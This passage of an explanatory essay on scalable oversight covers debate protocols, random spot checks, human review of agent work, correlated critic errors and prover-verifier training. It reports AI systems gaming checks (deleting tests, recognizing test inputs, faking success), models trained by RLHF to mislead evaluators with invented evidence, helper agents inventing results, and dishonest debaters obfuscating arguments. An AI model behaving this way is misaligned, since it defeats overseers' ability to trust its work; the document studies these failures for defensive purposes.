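Leike and colleagues left open whether people can keep errors within a limit at every step of recursive reward modeling. If so, people could argue that the whole chain of agents is reliable, much as a proof by induction extends a result from each number to the next.

Errors can also grow or shrink when a supervisor combines several assessments. Suppose each of the 17 transit answers has a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others. If her decision requires all of them to be right, the chance that they are is only 42%. But if she adds up ten cost estimates of similar size, each with an independent error of about 20%, the errors partly cancel and the total is off by only about 6%. If all ten estimates are 20% too low because the same model underestimates construction work, the total is also 20% too low.

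Leike and colleagues suggest using groups of agents, or training agents to look for mistakes and counteract them. If three critics each give a wrong verdict 10% of the time, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time when their errors are independent, but 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues tested iterated amplification on five small problems, such as finding the shortest path through a network. Answers were slightly less accurate at each deeper level, because each depended on several answers from the level below. The system still learned all five problems, at worst somewhat more slowly than a system trained on the correct answers. However, a hand-written algorithm divided the questions, so the experiments don't show whether people can divide real decisions well. The problems also had exact answers and involved no value judgments.

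### Which parts to inspect

A supervisor can ask about the largest risks in a hundred-page design document without reading all of it. Christiano and colleagues hope that she can keep splitting the question into smaller ones until each depends on a few facts in one part of the document, then read only those parts.

When an assessment cites its evidence, an engineer can follow the citation to check whether the critic's claim is true. This is usually the easiest spot check, but it covers only things the critic noticed.

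The supervisor can also look where critics disagree. Suppose 10 of the theatre program's 1,000 modules are flawed, and two critics each miss 20% of flawed modules and raise false alarms on 5% of sound ones. If their errors are independent, the modules divide as follows:

| Critics' reports | Modules | Flawed modules among them, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Both report a flaw | 9 | 6.4 |
| Only one reports a flaw | 97 | 3.2 |
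| Neither reports a flaw | 894 | 0.4 |

The engineers should start with the nine modules that both critics flagged. The 97 that only one flagged should come next, since about one in 30 of them is flawed, compared with one in 100 in the whole program. However, if both critics always miss the same flaws, two flawed modules are among those that neither flagged, and comparing the critics gives the engineers no reason to open them.

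Random checks can find such flaws, because they don't depend on what the critics noticed. If a share p of the parts is flawed and an engineer inspects n parts chosen at random from a very large design, the probability of missing every flaw is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.01 and n = 300, this is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Random checks are therefore good at showing that a design has many flaws, but they rarely find a flaw that occurs only once:

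| Share of parts that are flawed | Chance that 300 checks find a flaw | Checks needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95% | About 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 26% | About 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3% | About 30,000 |

At half an hour each, 300 checks take 150 hours. If a design has 10,000 parts and one of them is fatally flawed, engineers would have to inspect 9,500 for a 95% chance of finding it. Their chances are much better if they know which parts could contain the flaw. If only the 500 parts that handle emergencies could, inspecting 300 of those would give them a 60% chance of finding it.

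These figures assume that an engineer recognizes every flaw on sight and that each flaw lies within a single part. If two of the theatre program's 1,000 modules conflict, a random sample of 300 contains both only about 9% of the time, and even then the engineer must think to compare them.

### Using a debate to find the right part

A debate between AI systems can lead a supervisor to a rare flaw much faster if one of the systems knows where it is. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give the example of a pull request that is too large for a person to review carefully:

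1. The reviewing system claims that one function returns a wrong value for a certain input.
2. The system that wrote the code traces the function step by step and argues that the value is right.
3. The reviewer disputes a single step, which uses a library, and claims that the library behaves differently.
4. The author cites the library's documentation.
5. The reviewer replies that the documentation doesn't match the version of the library in actual use.

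A person can quickly look up the version and decide who is right without understanding the rest of the code. If every exchange halves the amount of code in dispute, 20 exchanges can narrow a million lines to one. Fourteen exchanges can single out one part out of 10,000, which 300 random checks would almost certainly miss.

The rules have to prevent a dishonest debater from winning by other means. *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano's 2020 report on experiments with human debaters and judges, describes several problems they found and fixed. Dishonest debaters avoided precise answers, so the researchers made both sides state explicit claims. A debater could also make a vague statement and later pick the most convenient meaning. The rules for AI debaters therefore let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater, which doesn't know which part of the argument is now in dispute. If the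 claims are individually true but misleading together, the debaters can argue about whether they support the conclusion.

### Arguments too large to search

The researchers could not fix what they call the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can give a long argument for a false conclusion in which a few steps are wrong and neither side knows which ones. The honest debater can only reply that there must be a mistake somewhere.

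For example, RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. An honest debater can use a fast test to show that it isn't prime. A dishonest debater says it is prime, and splits this into the claims that the number has no prime factor below some value X and that it has none above X. The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false, but finding out which would help to factor the number. If the judge picks one of the claims to examine, the dishonest debater splits it again, and so on. Almost every small claim the judge checks will be true.

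Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat debate, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments like it. They were more concerned about physics questions, such as ones about icebergs and a ball on a string, for which they could construct false arguments that they couldn't tell apart from honest ones. To make such an argument, a debater repeatedly picks a related claim that is probably true if the desired conclusion is true and has about a 50% chance of being true otherwise. After many steps, the debater usually has enough plausible false claims to support the conclusion.

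Honest arguments can be just as long and depend on just as many steps. In one of the researchers' examples, the two sides' largest disagreement about any step was between about 100% and 96% certainty. The judge would often have needed to be at least 99% sure to favour the honest side, which they considered unreasonable to expect.

They concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if random checks would reveal a flaw. Random checks would do so if the argument is short enough, or if many steps would have to be wrong for its conclusion to be false. If one false step in 10,000 can ruin the argument, 300 random checks find it only 3% of the time. And if the judge can check every step, a debate is unnecessary, since the debaters could write out their full arguments for a trained model to check.

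### Letting one side estimate instead of search

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate to reduce this problem. The prover defends a claim, such as "this code is correct", and divides it into subclaims. The estimator gives the probability that each subclaim is true, but doesn't have to find the false one. The prover then picks a subclaim whose probability seems wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. The two systems repeat this process on that subclaim until they reach one that a person can judge.

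In every round before the last, the rules compare the estimator's probability for the current claim with the probability implied by its estimates for the subclaims. If the prover correctly predicted the direction of any difference, it gains and the estimator loses the same amount. In the last round, the person's judgment replaces the estimates for the subclaims.

Suppose the prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. Whichever one the prover picks is probably true, so the estimate is off by only 0.1. If the same thing happens in the next round, the error shrinks to 0.01. The prover therefore gains very little from an argument whose flaw it can't find.

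An estimator could also try to defeat honest provers by doubting everything. An honest prover responds by picking the subclaim with the largest error in each round. The possible rewards grow every round, so when the estimator contradicts itself or the human judge, the prover gains more than it lost earlier.

However, this works only if small doubts about the subclaims can't add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. The researchers call an argument ρ-stable if the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. They give the example of a drug that two-thirds of published studies support. The majority disappears only if a quarter of the supporting studies are wrong, so ρ is 4. If a conclusion needs all of its 100 subclaims to be true, ρ is 100, and the estimator can reject the argument by assigning each subclaim only a 1%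 chance of being false.

For a debate with d levels of subclaims, the main theorem has two parts:

- **Honest provers can win.** If a prover can answer every subclaim correctly and its arguments are ρ-stable, it can expect a reward of at least 1/ρᵈ⁺¹ against any estimator.
- **Dishonest provers gain less.** Against any prover, there is an estimator that holds the prover's average reward to at most c/ρᵈ⁺¹ + η. Here c is the share of questions that the prover answers correctly, and η is a small margin. This part doesn't require stable arguments.

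If the estimator plays well enough, a prover that is right 80% of the time can therefore earn at most 80% as much as an honest one, plus η. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, but not vastly more if each round has few subclaims. Each extra subclaim multiplies the bound on the estimator's computation by about eight.

Stability also determines how much training the method needs. If an argument has 10,000 steps because each claim splits into ten subclaims over four levels, picking subclaims at random would take about 10,000 debates to catch one flaw. With ρ = 4, it takes on the order of 4⁴ = 256 debates before training has a useful signal. If every subclaim is necessary, ρ is 10 and the method is no better than picking at random.

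The theorem is about average rewards, so a judge may still be wrong about a particular design. The method also rejects some correct arguments because they aren't stable. It can reject a correct mathematical proof for this reason, since one wrong step can invalidate a whole proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest using Lean for mathematical subclaims and prover-estimator debate for less exact ones.

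Training also might not produce the estimator that the theorem describes. The proof constructs it with a procedure that needs the correct answers, so nobody can run the procedure in practice. The researchers recommend training the estimator several times for each update to the prover, but they report no experiments. A July 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the main theorem by changing the definition of stability.

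*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) argues that a debater can follow the rules honestly and still cause harm by disclosing information in the transcript that it should have kept private.

### How people check an agent's work

Even with good critics, a person may misread the assessments or overlook a flaw in the part she inspects. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, using Magentic-UI, an AI agent that uses a web browser. Each of their three studies had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology company.

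In the first study, participants supervised the agent with its usual display, a record of its steps with summaries and screenshots. One task was to calculate how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the 12 completed attempts gave a wrong answer. In six attempts, the agent couldn't find the price for a child and guessed it, and only three of those participants noticed the guess. People found the record long and repetitive, and many looked mainly at the final answer.

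The second study compared three shorter displays of finished tasks. The flowchart showed the agent's steps. The citation display explained the answer in text with links to screenshots. The specification display listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, and marked the requirements the agent had met.

| Display | Correct judgments of wrong answers | Correct judgments of right answers | Average time per task |
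|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 391 seconds |
| Citation | 52% | 83% | 390 seconds |
| Specification | 65% | 100% | 525 seconds |

People who accepted wrong answers often explained that the agent's process looked reasonable. The flowchart may have encouraged this, because a sequence of steps can be sensible even if the agent carried out one of them badly. But each display had its own three tasks, so the tasks may account for some of the difference between displays.

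For the third study, the researchers linked the requirements and assumptions to the full record, so that clicking on one opened the evidence for it. Each participant used both this display and the usual one, so the researchers could compare them. The tasks were balanced between the displays, and half of the agent's answers were wrong.

| Result | Usual display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| All judgments that were correct | 73% | 77% |
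| Time to identify a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |

The difference in accuracy is only two judgments out of 48. The reported averages imply that participants caught 13 of 24 wrong answers with either display, and that the improvement came entirely from rejecting fewer right answers. They were faster with the new display but also more confident when they were wrong. With so few participants, the gain in speed could be due to chance, and the increase in confidence is only slightly more certain.

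The researchers made the new display by hand and based it on the agent's own account. If the agent wrongly reported meeting a requirement, the display showed a green check mark. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these marks contributed to the false confidence. The hospital director would have more reason to trust a check mark from a separate test of the program than one that repeated the generator's claim.

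Participants often checked things that were easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. One said they could check particular facts but not whether the agent's search was complete. They also disagreed about what counted as a correct answer. In the first study, three participants noticed that the aquarium's prices varied by day, and each wanted a different calculation. A critic can't settle such a question unless the supervisor explains what she wants.

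These results also affect how many random checks are needed. If an engineer recognizes only 13 of every 24 flaws she looks at, and 1% of the parts are flawed, the chance that 300 checks miss every flaw rises from 5% to about 20%. She would need about 550 checks to bring it back to 5%. Engineers who examine single modules may do better or worse than people judging an agent's web searches, and an organization can measure this by planting known flaws among the parts the engineers inspect.

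## How supervision through summaries goes wrong

An organization can plant known flaws in designs to measure how many its critics and engineers miss. The measurement stays valid only while new designs resemble the old ones, and training the generator on the critics' scores changes the designs. Training removes the flaws that lower the scores and leaves the rest. If a critic catches 80 of every 100 flaws and the generator learns to avoid exactly those 80, the designs get much better, but the critic now misses every flaw that remains.

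### Optimizing what the critics measure

Suppose training can improve the theatre program in ways that the critics score, such as running cost, or in ways that none of them scores, such as how easily engineers can repair the code. Let a be the share of the generator's effort that goes into the scored qualities. With diminishing returns, the score might be √a and the value to the director √a + √(1 − a):

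| Share of effort on scored qualities | Score | Value to the director |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.45 | 1.34 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 1.41 |
| 80% | 0.89 | 1.34 |
| 95% | 0.97 | 1.20 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The score keeps rising as effort shifts, but the value peaks when effort is split evenly. Moving the last 5% of effort raises the score by less than 0.03 and lowers the value by 0.2. A director who saw only the scores would think the program was still improving. Adding a critic for ease of repair would protect only that quality, and any list of aspects may be incomplete.

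Picking the best-scoring of a hundred candidates favours those the critic overrates. Training has a stronger effect because it changes which candidates the generator produces. Leike and colleagues described BLEU, a standard score for machine translation, as a poor proxy that leads to degenerate results when a system optimizes it directly.

A generator is reward hacking when it earns a high score without doing the intended work. Developers often train coding agents using tests as a proxy for a correct repair. According to *Coding or Cheating?* (2026), this training reinforces any behaviour that passes the tests, whether or not it solves the problem. Known tricks include deleting tests, writing code that recognizes the test inputs, and ending the program early with a success signal.

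*Incident-Arena* (2026) describes agents that deliberately chose a temporary recovery over a durable repair to pass the checks. A check that runs soon after the repair may not detect the difference. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that downloaded the published version of a test file instead of writing its own. The same paper doesn't count every undeserved pass as reward hacking. One agent passed after putting seven working tests in a new file, although the instructions for grading required an existing one. This shows a gap in the checks but no attempt to exploit it.

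*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tracked reward hacking over a whole training run at Google DeepMind. The researchers trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model, Flash Lite, as the judge. The judge voted independently eight times on each solution, and the reward was the share of favourable votes. The researchers could compare the reward with the correct answers, which they had but did not use in this training.

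The reward kept rising, but accuracy peaked and then declined. To see whether the judge could still tell right answers from wrong ones, the researchers used the Matthews correlation coefficient:

MCC = (RA × WR − WA × RR) / √((RA + WA)(RA + RR)(WR + WA)(WR + RR))

RA and RR are the numbers of right answers that the judge accepts and rejects, and WA and WR are the same for wrong answers. A coefficient of 1 means that every verdict is correct, and 0 means that the verdicts are unrelated to whether the answers are right. Suppose 70 of 100 answers are right, and the judge accepts 65 of those and 10 of the 30 wrong ones. The average reward is 0.75 and the coefficient is 0.63. If the generator learns to write solutions so that the judge accepts 69 of the right answers and 25 of the wrong ones, the reward rises to 0.94 and the coefficient falls to 0.29, although still only 70 answers are right.

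In the experiment, the coefficient fell steadily without a critic. It stayed stable for much longer when the researchers added a critic that argued against each solution before the judge voted. The critic was the same model in a second role, and its reward was 1 minus the generator's.

| Training method | Highest accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
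| Correct answers instead of a judge | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the correct answers. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued. Developers without the correct answers can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't rely on stopping training then.

However, the critic could exploit the judge too. In early runs its critiques grew longer, and it won almost every debate because the judge favoured longer ones. Kenton and colleagues had to limit critiques to 150 words, which left less room for useful explanations. They think a critic will probably learn to exploit the judge unless developers restrict it. Their results also cover only mathematics problems with a single final answer, which are much smaller than a million-line program.

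A second remedy is to add an evaluator that the generator can't access. In the tests described in *Reward Hacking Challenges Oversight of Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), the agent can read one evaluator and sometimes edit it, while a second evaluator recomputes the result on data the agent can't see. If the first score is much better than the second, the supervisor has reason to suspect reward hacking. This works only if the hidden evaluator measures what the visible one leaves out and developers don't use its scores for training.

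### Learning to look right

A person's approval is also a score, and a generator can raise it by improving its designs or by making their flaws harder to notice. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a generator on a reward model's predictions of that approval.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training makes models more convincing without making them more accurate. They used two tasks:

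- In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a passage of about 5,000 tokens and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right.
- In the programming task, a model wrote a short program. Ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct, and could run it on tests of their own.

The researchers trained the reading model separately with two reward models, a general one based on public preferences between chatbot answers and one based on ratings of similar arguments. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two easiest tests for each problem, since a pilot study had shown that evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. Evaluators then judged outputs for 250 questions in each setting, without knowing whether a model had received the training.

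| Setting | Change in approval | Evaluators' errors, before and after | Wrong outputs approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific reward | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' accuracy barely changed. Evaluators spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model (558 seconds compared with 540), so they weren't taking less care. But the trained model's programs were harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions, and its wrong programs often passed every test the evaluators wrote. On the reading task, the untrained model's arguments sometimes started by supporting one answer and ended by supporting the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent and supported wrong answers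 with more convincing invented evidence, including statistics.

The study is now hard to take at face value. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll inspected its code and found that, on the reading task, it cut each passage so short that 86 to 88% of examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models did not see the passage at all. On the programming task, the code cut off about a third of the problem descriptions.

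Chandna and colleagues repeated the reading experiment with the general reward. With the original set-up, the reward rose and accuracy fell slightly, as Wen and colleagues had reported. When they used a newer model that reasoned before answering and gave both models the full passage, accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They did not repeat the other two settings or the tests with human evaluators. Wen and colleagues replied that they had left information out on purpose, because real evaluators also judge with limited information.

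This reply is somewhat persuasive for large designs, because a reward model that rates an argument about a story it hasn't seen is in much the same position as a director who reads two pages about a million lines of code. But the missing information doesn't explain the whole result. When Chandna and colleagues cut the passages again and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance but did not fall as the reward rose. The study therefore shows that approval can rise without accuracy rising, but its figures are a poor guide to how often this happens in ordinary training.

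Its critics accept the general concern that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, and they say this has already happened in products trained on user feedback. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) argues that the incentive makes models indifferent to truth and leads to empty rhetoric, unverified claims and statements that are true but misleading.

When Wen and colleagues trained models on actual correctness instead of approval, the models became more accurate and misled evaluators far less often. Developers can train on correctness when a program has thorough tests, but not for most large designs. Detecting misleading models after training may also be difficult. Wen and colleagues tested a detector that looks for signs of bad behaviour in a model's internal activity. It worked well on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but it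 was little better than chance on the models from this study.

### Scoring advice as if the client had accepted it

In section 25 of his 2019 report, Drexler suggests changing what the system optimizes. An adviser that optimizes its advice for results has a reason to manipulate the client, because advice has no results unless someone follows it. Developers could instead optimize for the results the advice would have if the client accepted it. If rejected advice is worth 0, the two scores are

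Score for results = P(accepted) × V

Score for results if accepted = V

V is the expected value of the design once it is in use, and P(accepted) is the probability that the client accepts it. The table gives an example:

| Advice | Chance of acceptance | Score for results | Score for results if accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| The better program, with its risks described honestly | 60% | 6 | 10 |
| The better program, with its risks played down | 95% | 9.5 | 10 |
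| A worse program that is easy to sell | 90% | 6.3 | 7 |

An honest description of the better program gets the lowest mark under the first score. With the second score, the better program wins whether the system describes its risks honestly or plays them down. This removes one reason to mislead the director but gives the system no reason to inform her, so the developers still have to train it to describe risks accurately.

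Developers also need to apply the rule carefully when they score advice by its real results. Suppose a program is worth 12 at half of all hospitals and 4 at the other half. If every hospital adopts it, the average is 8. An adviser that deters the second group raises the average among adopters to 12, although those hospitals would have benefited. Developers can prevent this by scoring every recommendation on its predicted result, whether or not the hospital accepted it, but the scores then depend on how accurate the predictions are.

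Drexler proposes that the adviser offer several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and leave the choice to the client. For each option in a good set, any alternative that is better in one respect is worse in another. The assessments would be only as good as the system's abilities allow, but a wish to influence the client would not distort them.

Competition could undermine this proposal too. Drexler expects that if developers measure success by demand for their systems, the most appealing advice will win and will often be harmful, just as the news stories that attract the most attention are often false. A hospital group that buys critics from outside can reduce this pressure by paying for flaws its engineers confirm rather than for reports its directors like.

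### Critics that miss the same flaws

Two critics that each miss 20% of flaws jointly miss only 4% if their errors are independent, since 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04. If they always miss the same flaws, they jointly miss 20%, and the second critic adds nothing. Between these extremes, the joint miss rate is

q² + ρq(1 − q)

Here q is each critic's miss rate and ρ is the correlation between their misses. The last column of the table assumes that one design in ten has a flaw and that neither critic raises false alarms.

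| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both critics miss | Designs that are flawed despite passing both |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 0.25 | 8% | 0.9% |
| 0.5 | 12% | 1.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 2.2% |

Adding more critics doesn't solve this problem. Suppose 10% of flaws are of a kind that no available model detects, and each critic also misses one in nine of the others at random. One critic then misses 20% of flaws, two together miss 11.1%, and three miss 10.1%. More critics can't bring the rate below 10%. If each critic still missed 20% but their misses were independent, three together would miss only 0.8%.

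Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, measured how alike different models' mistakes are. They used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one from 71 models and the other from 349. For each pair of models, they took the questions both got wrong and counted how often the two gave the same wrong answer.

| Collection | Same wrong answer, on average | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
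|---|---|---|
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same basic architecture agreed more often. In the larger collection, each factor raised agreement by about seven percentage points. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even after the researchers accounted for these factors. One pair from different companies gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. Critics bought from two suppliers may therefore be less independent than a supervisor expects.

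The 60% figure describes which wrong answer two models choose, not how often both are wrong, so it isn't a correlation to put into the formula. Some wrong answers are also tempting to anyone. And if the answer key contains mistakes, two models that both answer correctly will appear to share an error. Questions with a mistaken key would make up a larger share of the apparent errors of accurate models, which could explain part of the trend.

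Kim and colleagues also tested using one model as a judge, grading other models against its answers. The judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. This inflation was often largest for models from the judge's own company. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own were wrong. A critic weaker than the generator may therefore raise false alarms about the best parts of a design.

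In a simulation of hiring, twenty firms each interviewed a quarter of the applicants. If the firms had chosen at random, 0.3% of applicants would have had no interviews. When each firm interviewed the top quarter as ranked by a randomly selected language model, about 20% had none. Some of those applicants were presumably weak candidates whom any good method would reject, but the result shows that twenty opinions can add little when they come from similar models.

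A critic can help even when it is the same model as the generator. It did in Kenton and colleagues' experiment, probably because its reward depended on finding faults. The supervisor can measure how much two critics' blind spots overlap by planting flaws and counting how many both miss. If each critic misses 20 of 100 flaws, and 12 of those are the same, the correlation between their misses is 0.5. With only 100 flaws, the true joint miss rate could be from about 6% to 20%. A test suite or a range analysis works so differently from a language model that it may share fewer of its blind spots.

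### Trusting an assessment too much

Even a critic with independent errors can make decisions worse if the supervisor overestimates its reliability. In the earlier example, the critic that misses 20% of flawed designs is useless when the loss from a flaw is 1,000, and the director should reject every design.

If she thinks the critic misses just 2%, she will put the chance of a flaw at about 0.2% and accept every design that passes. On average she then gains 8.55 from sound designs and loses 20 from flawed ones, a net loss of 11.45, whereas with no critic she would get 0. The critic is the same in both cases, so the loss comes entirely from her mistaken belief about how much it misses.

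An assessment can also discourage people from looking for themselves. Suppose an engineer who works alone finds 60% of flaws and a critic finds 50%, independently. If the engineer searches as carefully as before and then reads the critique, the two together find 80%. If the engineer checks only what the critic reports, they find 50%, fewer than the engineer would find without a critic.

Studies of assisted reviewers have had mixed results. In OpenAI's experiments with summaries and code, critiques helped people find more flaws. Magentic-UI's new display didn't help people catch more wrong answers, and they were more confident about the wrong answers they accepted. The critiques gave reviewers specific claims to check, whereas the display's green check marks made it look as if somebody had already checked. This probably explains the different results, though the studies also differ in many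 other ways.

An evaluator's confidence is also a poor guide to correctness when the output itself is persuasive. After Wen and colleagues trained a model on a reading task, evaluators called more of its wrong arguments correct with 100% confidence. On the programming task, where evaluators knew the problems were hard, most of the increase in wrong programs judged correct was at 75% confidence.

A supervisor can ask engineers to record their own verdict on a sample of modules before they see the critic's. This takes time, but it keeps them looking for flaws and shows how much the critic adds. She can also put the critic's measured miss rate beside each verdict. "No flaws found; this critic misses one flaw in five" is harder to mistake for a guarantee than a green check mark is.

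### What agents report about their own work

An agent that works for days usually delivers its own account of what it did, and a supervisor may have little else to read. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) compared such accounts with experts' judgments. They took the main research questions of two unpublished papers and gave each to an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use, and additional computing for experiments. The agent had to write a paper good enough for a leading conference, and researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed it.

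One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data a tabular model was built to handle. The agents did all the engineering without help. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Their first ideas resembled those of the original authors.

The authors nevertheless rejected both papers, giving one 2 out of 6 and the other 1. When they read them, they found these problems:

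- **Weak data.** The agents tested their ideas on small, artificial or hand-picked data sets, with little justification for the choice.
- **Conclusions that didn't follow.** After a few signals inside the model had failed to detect changed data, one agent concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed the paper, called this a kind of "proof by example".
- **Little that was new.** The paper on changed data made no original positive contribution, and Nguyen found its results close to earlier work.
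- **Unclear writing.** David Africa, who reviewed the paper on personas, found it so heavily hedged that he often couldn't tell what the agent had done.

The agents weren't hiding these problems. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs and code and found no experiments that an agent had concealed or misrepresented to make its conclusions more attractive. Both agents gave up marketable claims when the evidence went against them. Their accounts of individual results were mostly honest, but the research still wasn't good.

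The agents' assessments of their own papers were too generous. Each agent could send its draft to a copy of the model that was given only the paper and a review form. This reviewer never recommended acceptance, but it usually gave a "weak reject" to papers that the experts rejected outright. It also raised many of the experts' main objections, including the hand-picked data, but listed them among minor ones. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, although they needed a different approach.

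Both agents also had access to outside AI reviewers. The most lenient one recommended accepting early drafts, while the others were much more critical. Both agents gave the lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. A director who reads only such a report would learn that an independent reviewer had approved the work, but might not learn how many other reviewers had not approved it.

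Some reports were false. The main agents delegated tasks to helper agents, and the researchers found five cases in which a helper invented or misrepresented results. The main agents had been told to double-check their helpers' work and caught all five, so none reached the final papers. There may have been others that neither the agents nor the researchers noticed. In separate tests on standard benchmarks, members of the same group found that leading models are still poor at telling whether they have completed a task, though they complete more tasks than earlier models.

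A log of an agent's actions can be a better source than its explanation of them. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counts an attempt to cheat only if the commands the agent ran show that it was trying to cheat, because models differ greatly in how much of their reasoning they reveal. Language models read every attempt at a task, and people check each finding. The researchers record false claims of success separately from cheating, because either can occur without the other.

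Kirgis and colleagues studied only two research questions. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had answered the same questions themselves in other ways. Some members of the core team were also known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself rapidly. A repeat of one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same faults, and the researchers plan to test newer models. Since both papers were poor, the study can't show whether the AI reviewers recognized bad research or would have rejected good research too.

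The experts had worked on the same questions for months, which is rare among supervisors. Ordinary peer reviewers have much less knowledge to draw on. Kirgis and colleagues cite two trials in which the NeurIPS conference had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and a second committee would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. If the hospital director asks an outside engineer to review the theatre program, she should choose one who has built scheduling software for operating theatres, and get a second opinion before she relies on the first.

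## Designs made easier to assess

Even a reviewer who has built scheduling software for operating theatres will struggle with a million lines of tangled code. The hospital director can ask the generator for a program that is easier to judge instead of looking for better critics. She can require it to divide the program into parts that critics can check separately, state what each part assumes, and explain its choices. Developers can also train a generator to produce work that others can check.

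### Checking modules one at a time

An interface is a written statement of what a module promises to other modules and what it expects from them. Suppose the theatre program has a calendar module, which lists the day's operations in each room, and an emergency module, which looks for a gap where an urgent operation could fit. The interface says:

- The calendar gives the start and end time of every operation, in order.
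- No two operations in the same room overlap.

One critic reads only the calendar module and checks that it always keeps these promises. Another reads only the emergency module and checks that it finds every suitable gap in any list that keeps them. If both modules pass, they should work together. If every module has a complete interface, critics can check the whole program by checking each of its 1,000 modules once, instead of comparing 499,500 pairs.

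Someone also has to check that the promises together meet the director's requirements. If each interface is 20 lines long, they have to read 20,000 lines. At 500 lines an hour, this takes 40 hours, compared with 2,000 hours to read the full program.

The interface in this example omits cleaning. Suppose one operation ends at 11:00, the next starts at 12:30, and cleaning takes 15 minutes after every operation. The calendar records when the surgeon finishes, but the emergency module treats that as the time when the room becomes free, so it puts a 90-minute operation into a gap with only 60 usable minutes. Both modules pass their checks because each does what the interface requires. If an engineer adds the rule that end times include cleaning, the calendar module fails its check and the fault becomes visible.

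Interfaces also tend to leave out things that modules share without communicating, such as a database that slows down when two of them use it. Critics need a separate check for these, such as a trial run of the whole program.

A list of assumptions can reveal some of the gaps. A theatre nurse who couldn't find the cleaning fault in the code would immediately object to the sentence "a room is free as soon as the surgeon finishes". Explanations are easier to check when they refer to particular parts of the design. If an explanation names the module and lines behind the claim that "emergencies displace the least urgent operation", an engineer can confirm it in minutes instead of searching a million lines.

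Drexler's rule that poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection does little harm when the generator can produce many designs. In the earlier cost example, the cheapest of 100 candidate programs costs $74,900 a year on average if the supervisor knows every true cost. If she rejects 70 because their explanations are poor, the cheapest of the other 30 costs about $79,600, assuming that the quality of an explanation is unrelated to cost. She pays about $4,700 a year more for a program she can check. The rule does much more harm if there is only one design, such as the only known proof of a theorem.

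The rule also rewards a generator for writing persuasive explanations, and training that rewards looking right can make wrong work more convincing. Developers therefore need a way to reward explanations that help a reader tell correct work from incorrect work.

### Training a model to convince a weaker one

Legibility is how easily a given reader can follow an output and judge whether it is correct. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, tried to increase it by training a large model, the prover, against a small one, the verifier. In the main experiment at OpenAI, the verifier had about a thousandth of the prover's computing power in its initial training. The task was grade-school mathematics problems with known answers. The training works as follows:

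1. The researchers divide the problems into two halves, one for each model.
2. The verifier reads correct and incorrect solutions and learns to give the correct ones higher scores.
3. The prover receives a problem and one of two roles. In the "helpful" role, its goal is a correct solution that the verifier scores highly. In the "sneaky" role, its goal is an incorrect solution that the verifier scores highly.
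4. The researchers add the new solutions to the verifier's training data, return both models to their starting versions and repeat the process. A trick that fooled the verifier in one round becomes an example of a wrong solution in the next.

To calculate the reward, the researchers subtract the average score of a group of solutions from each solution's own score. If the result, V′, is positive, the reward is

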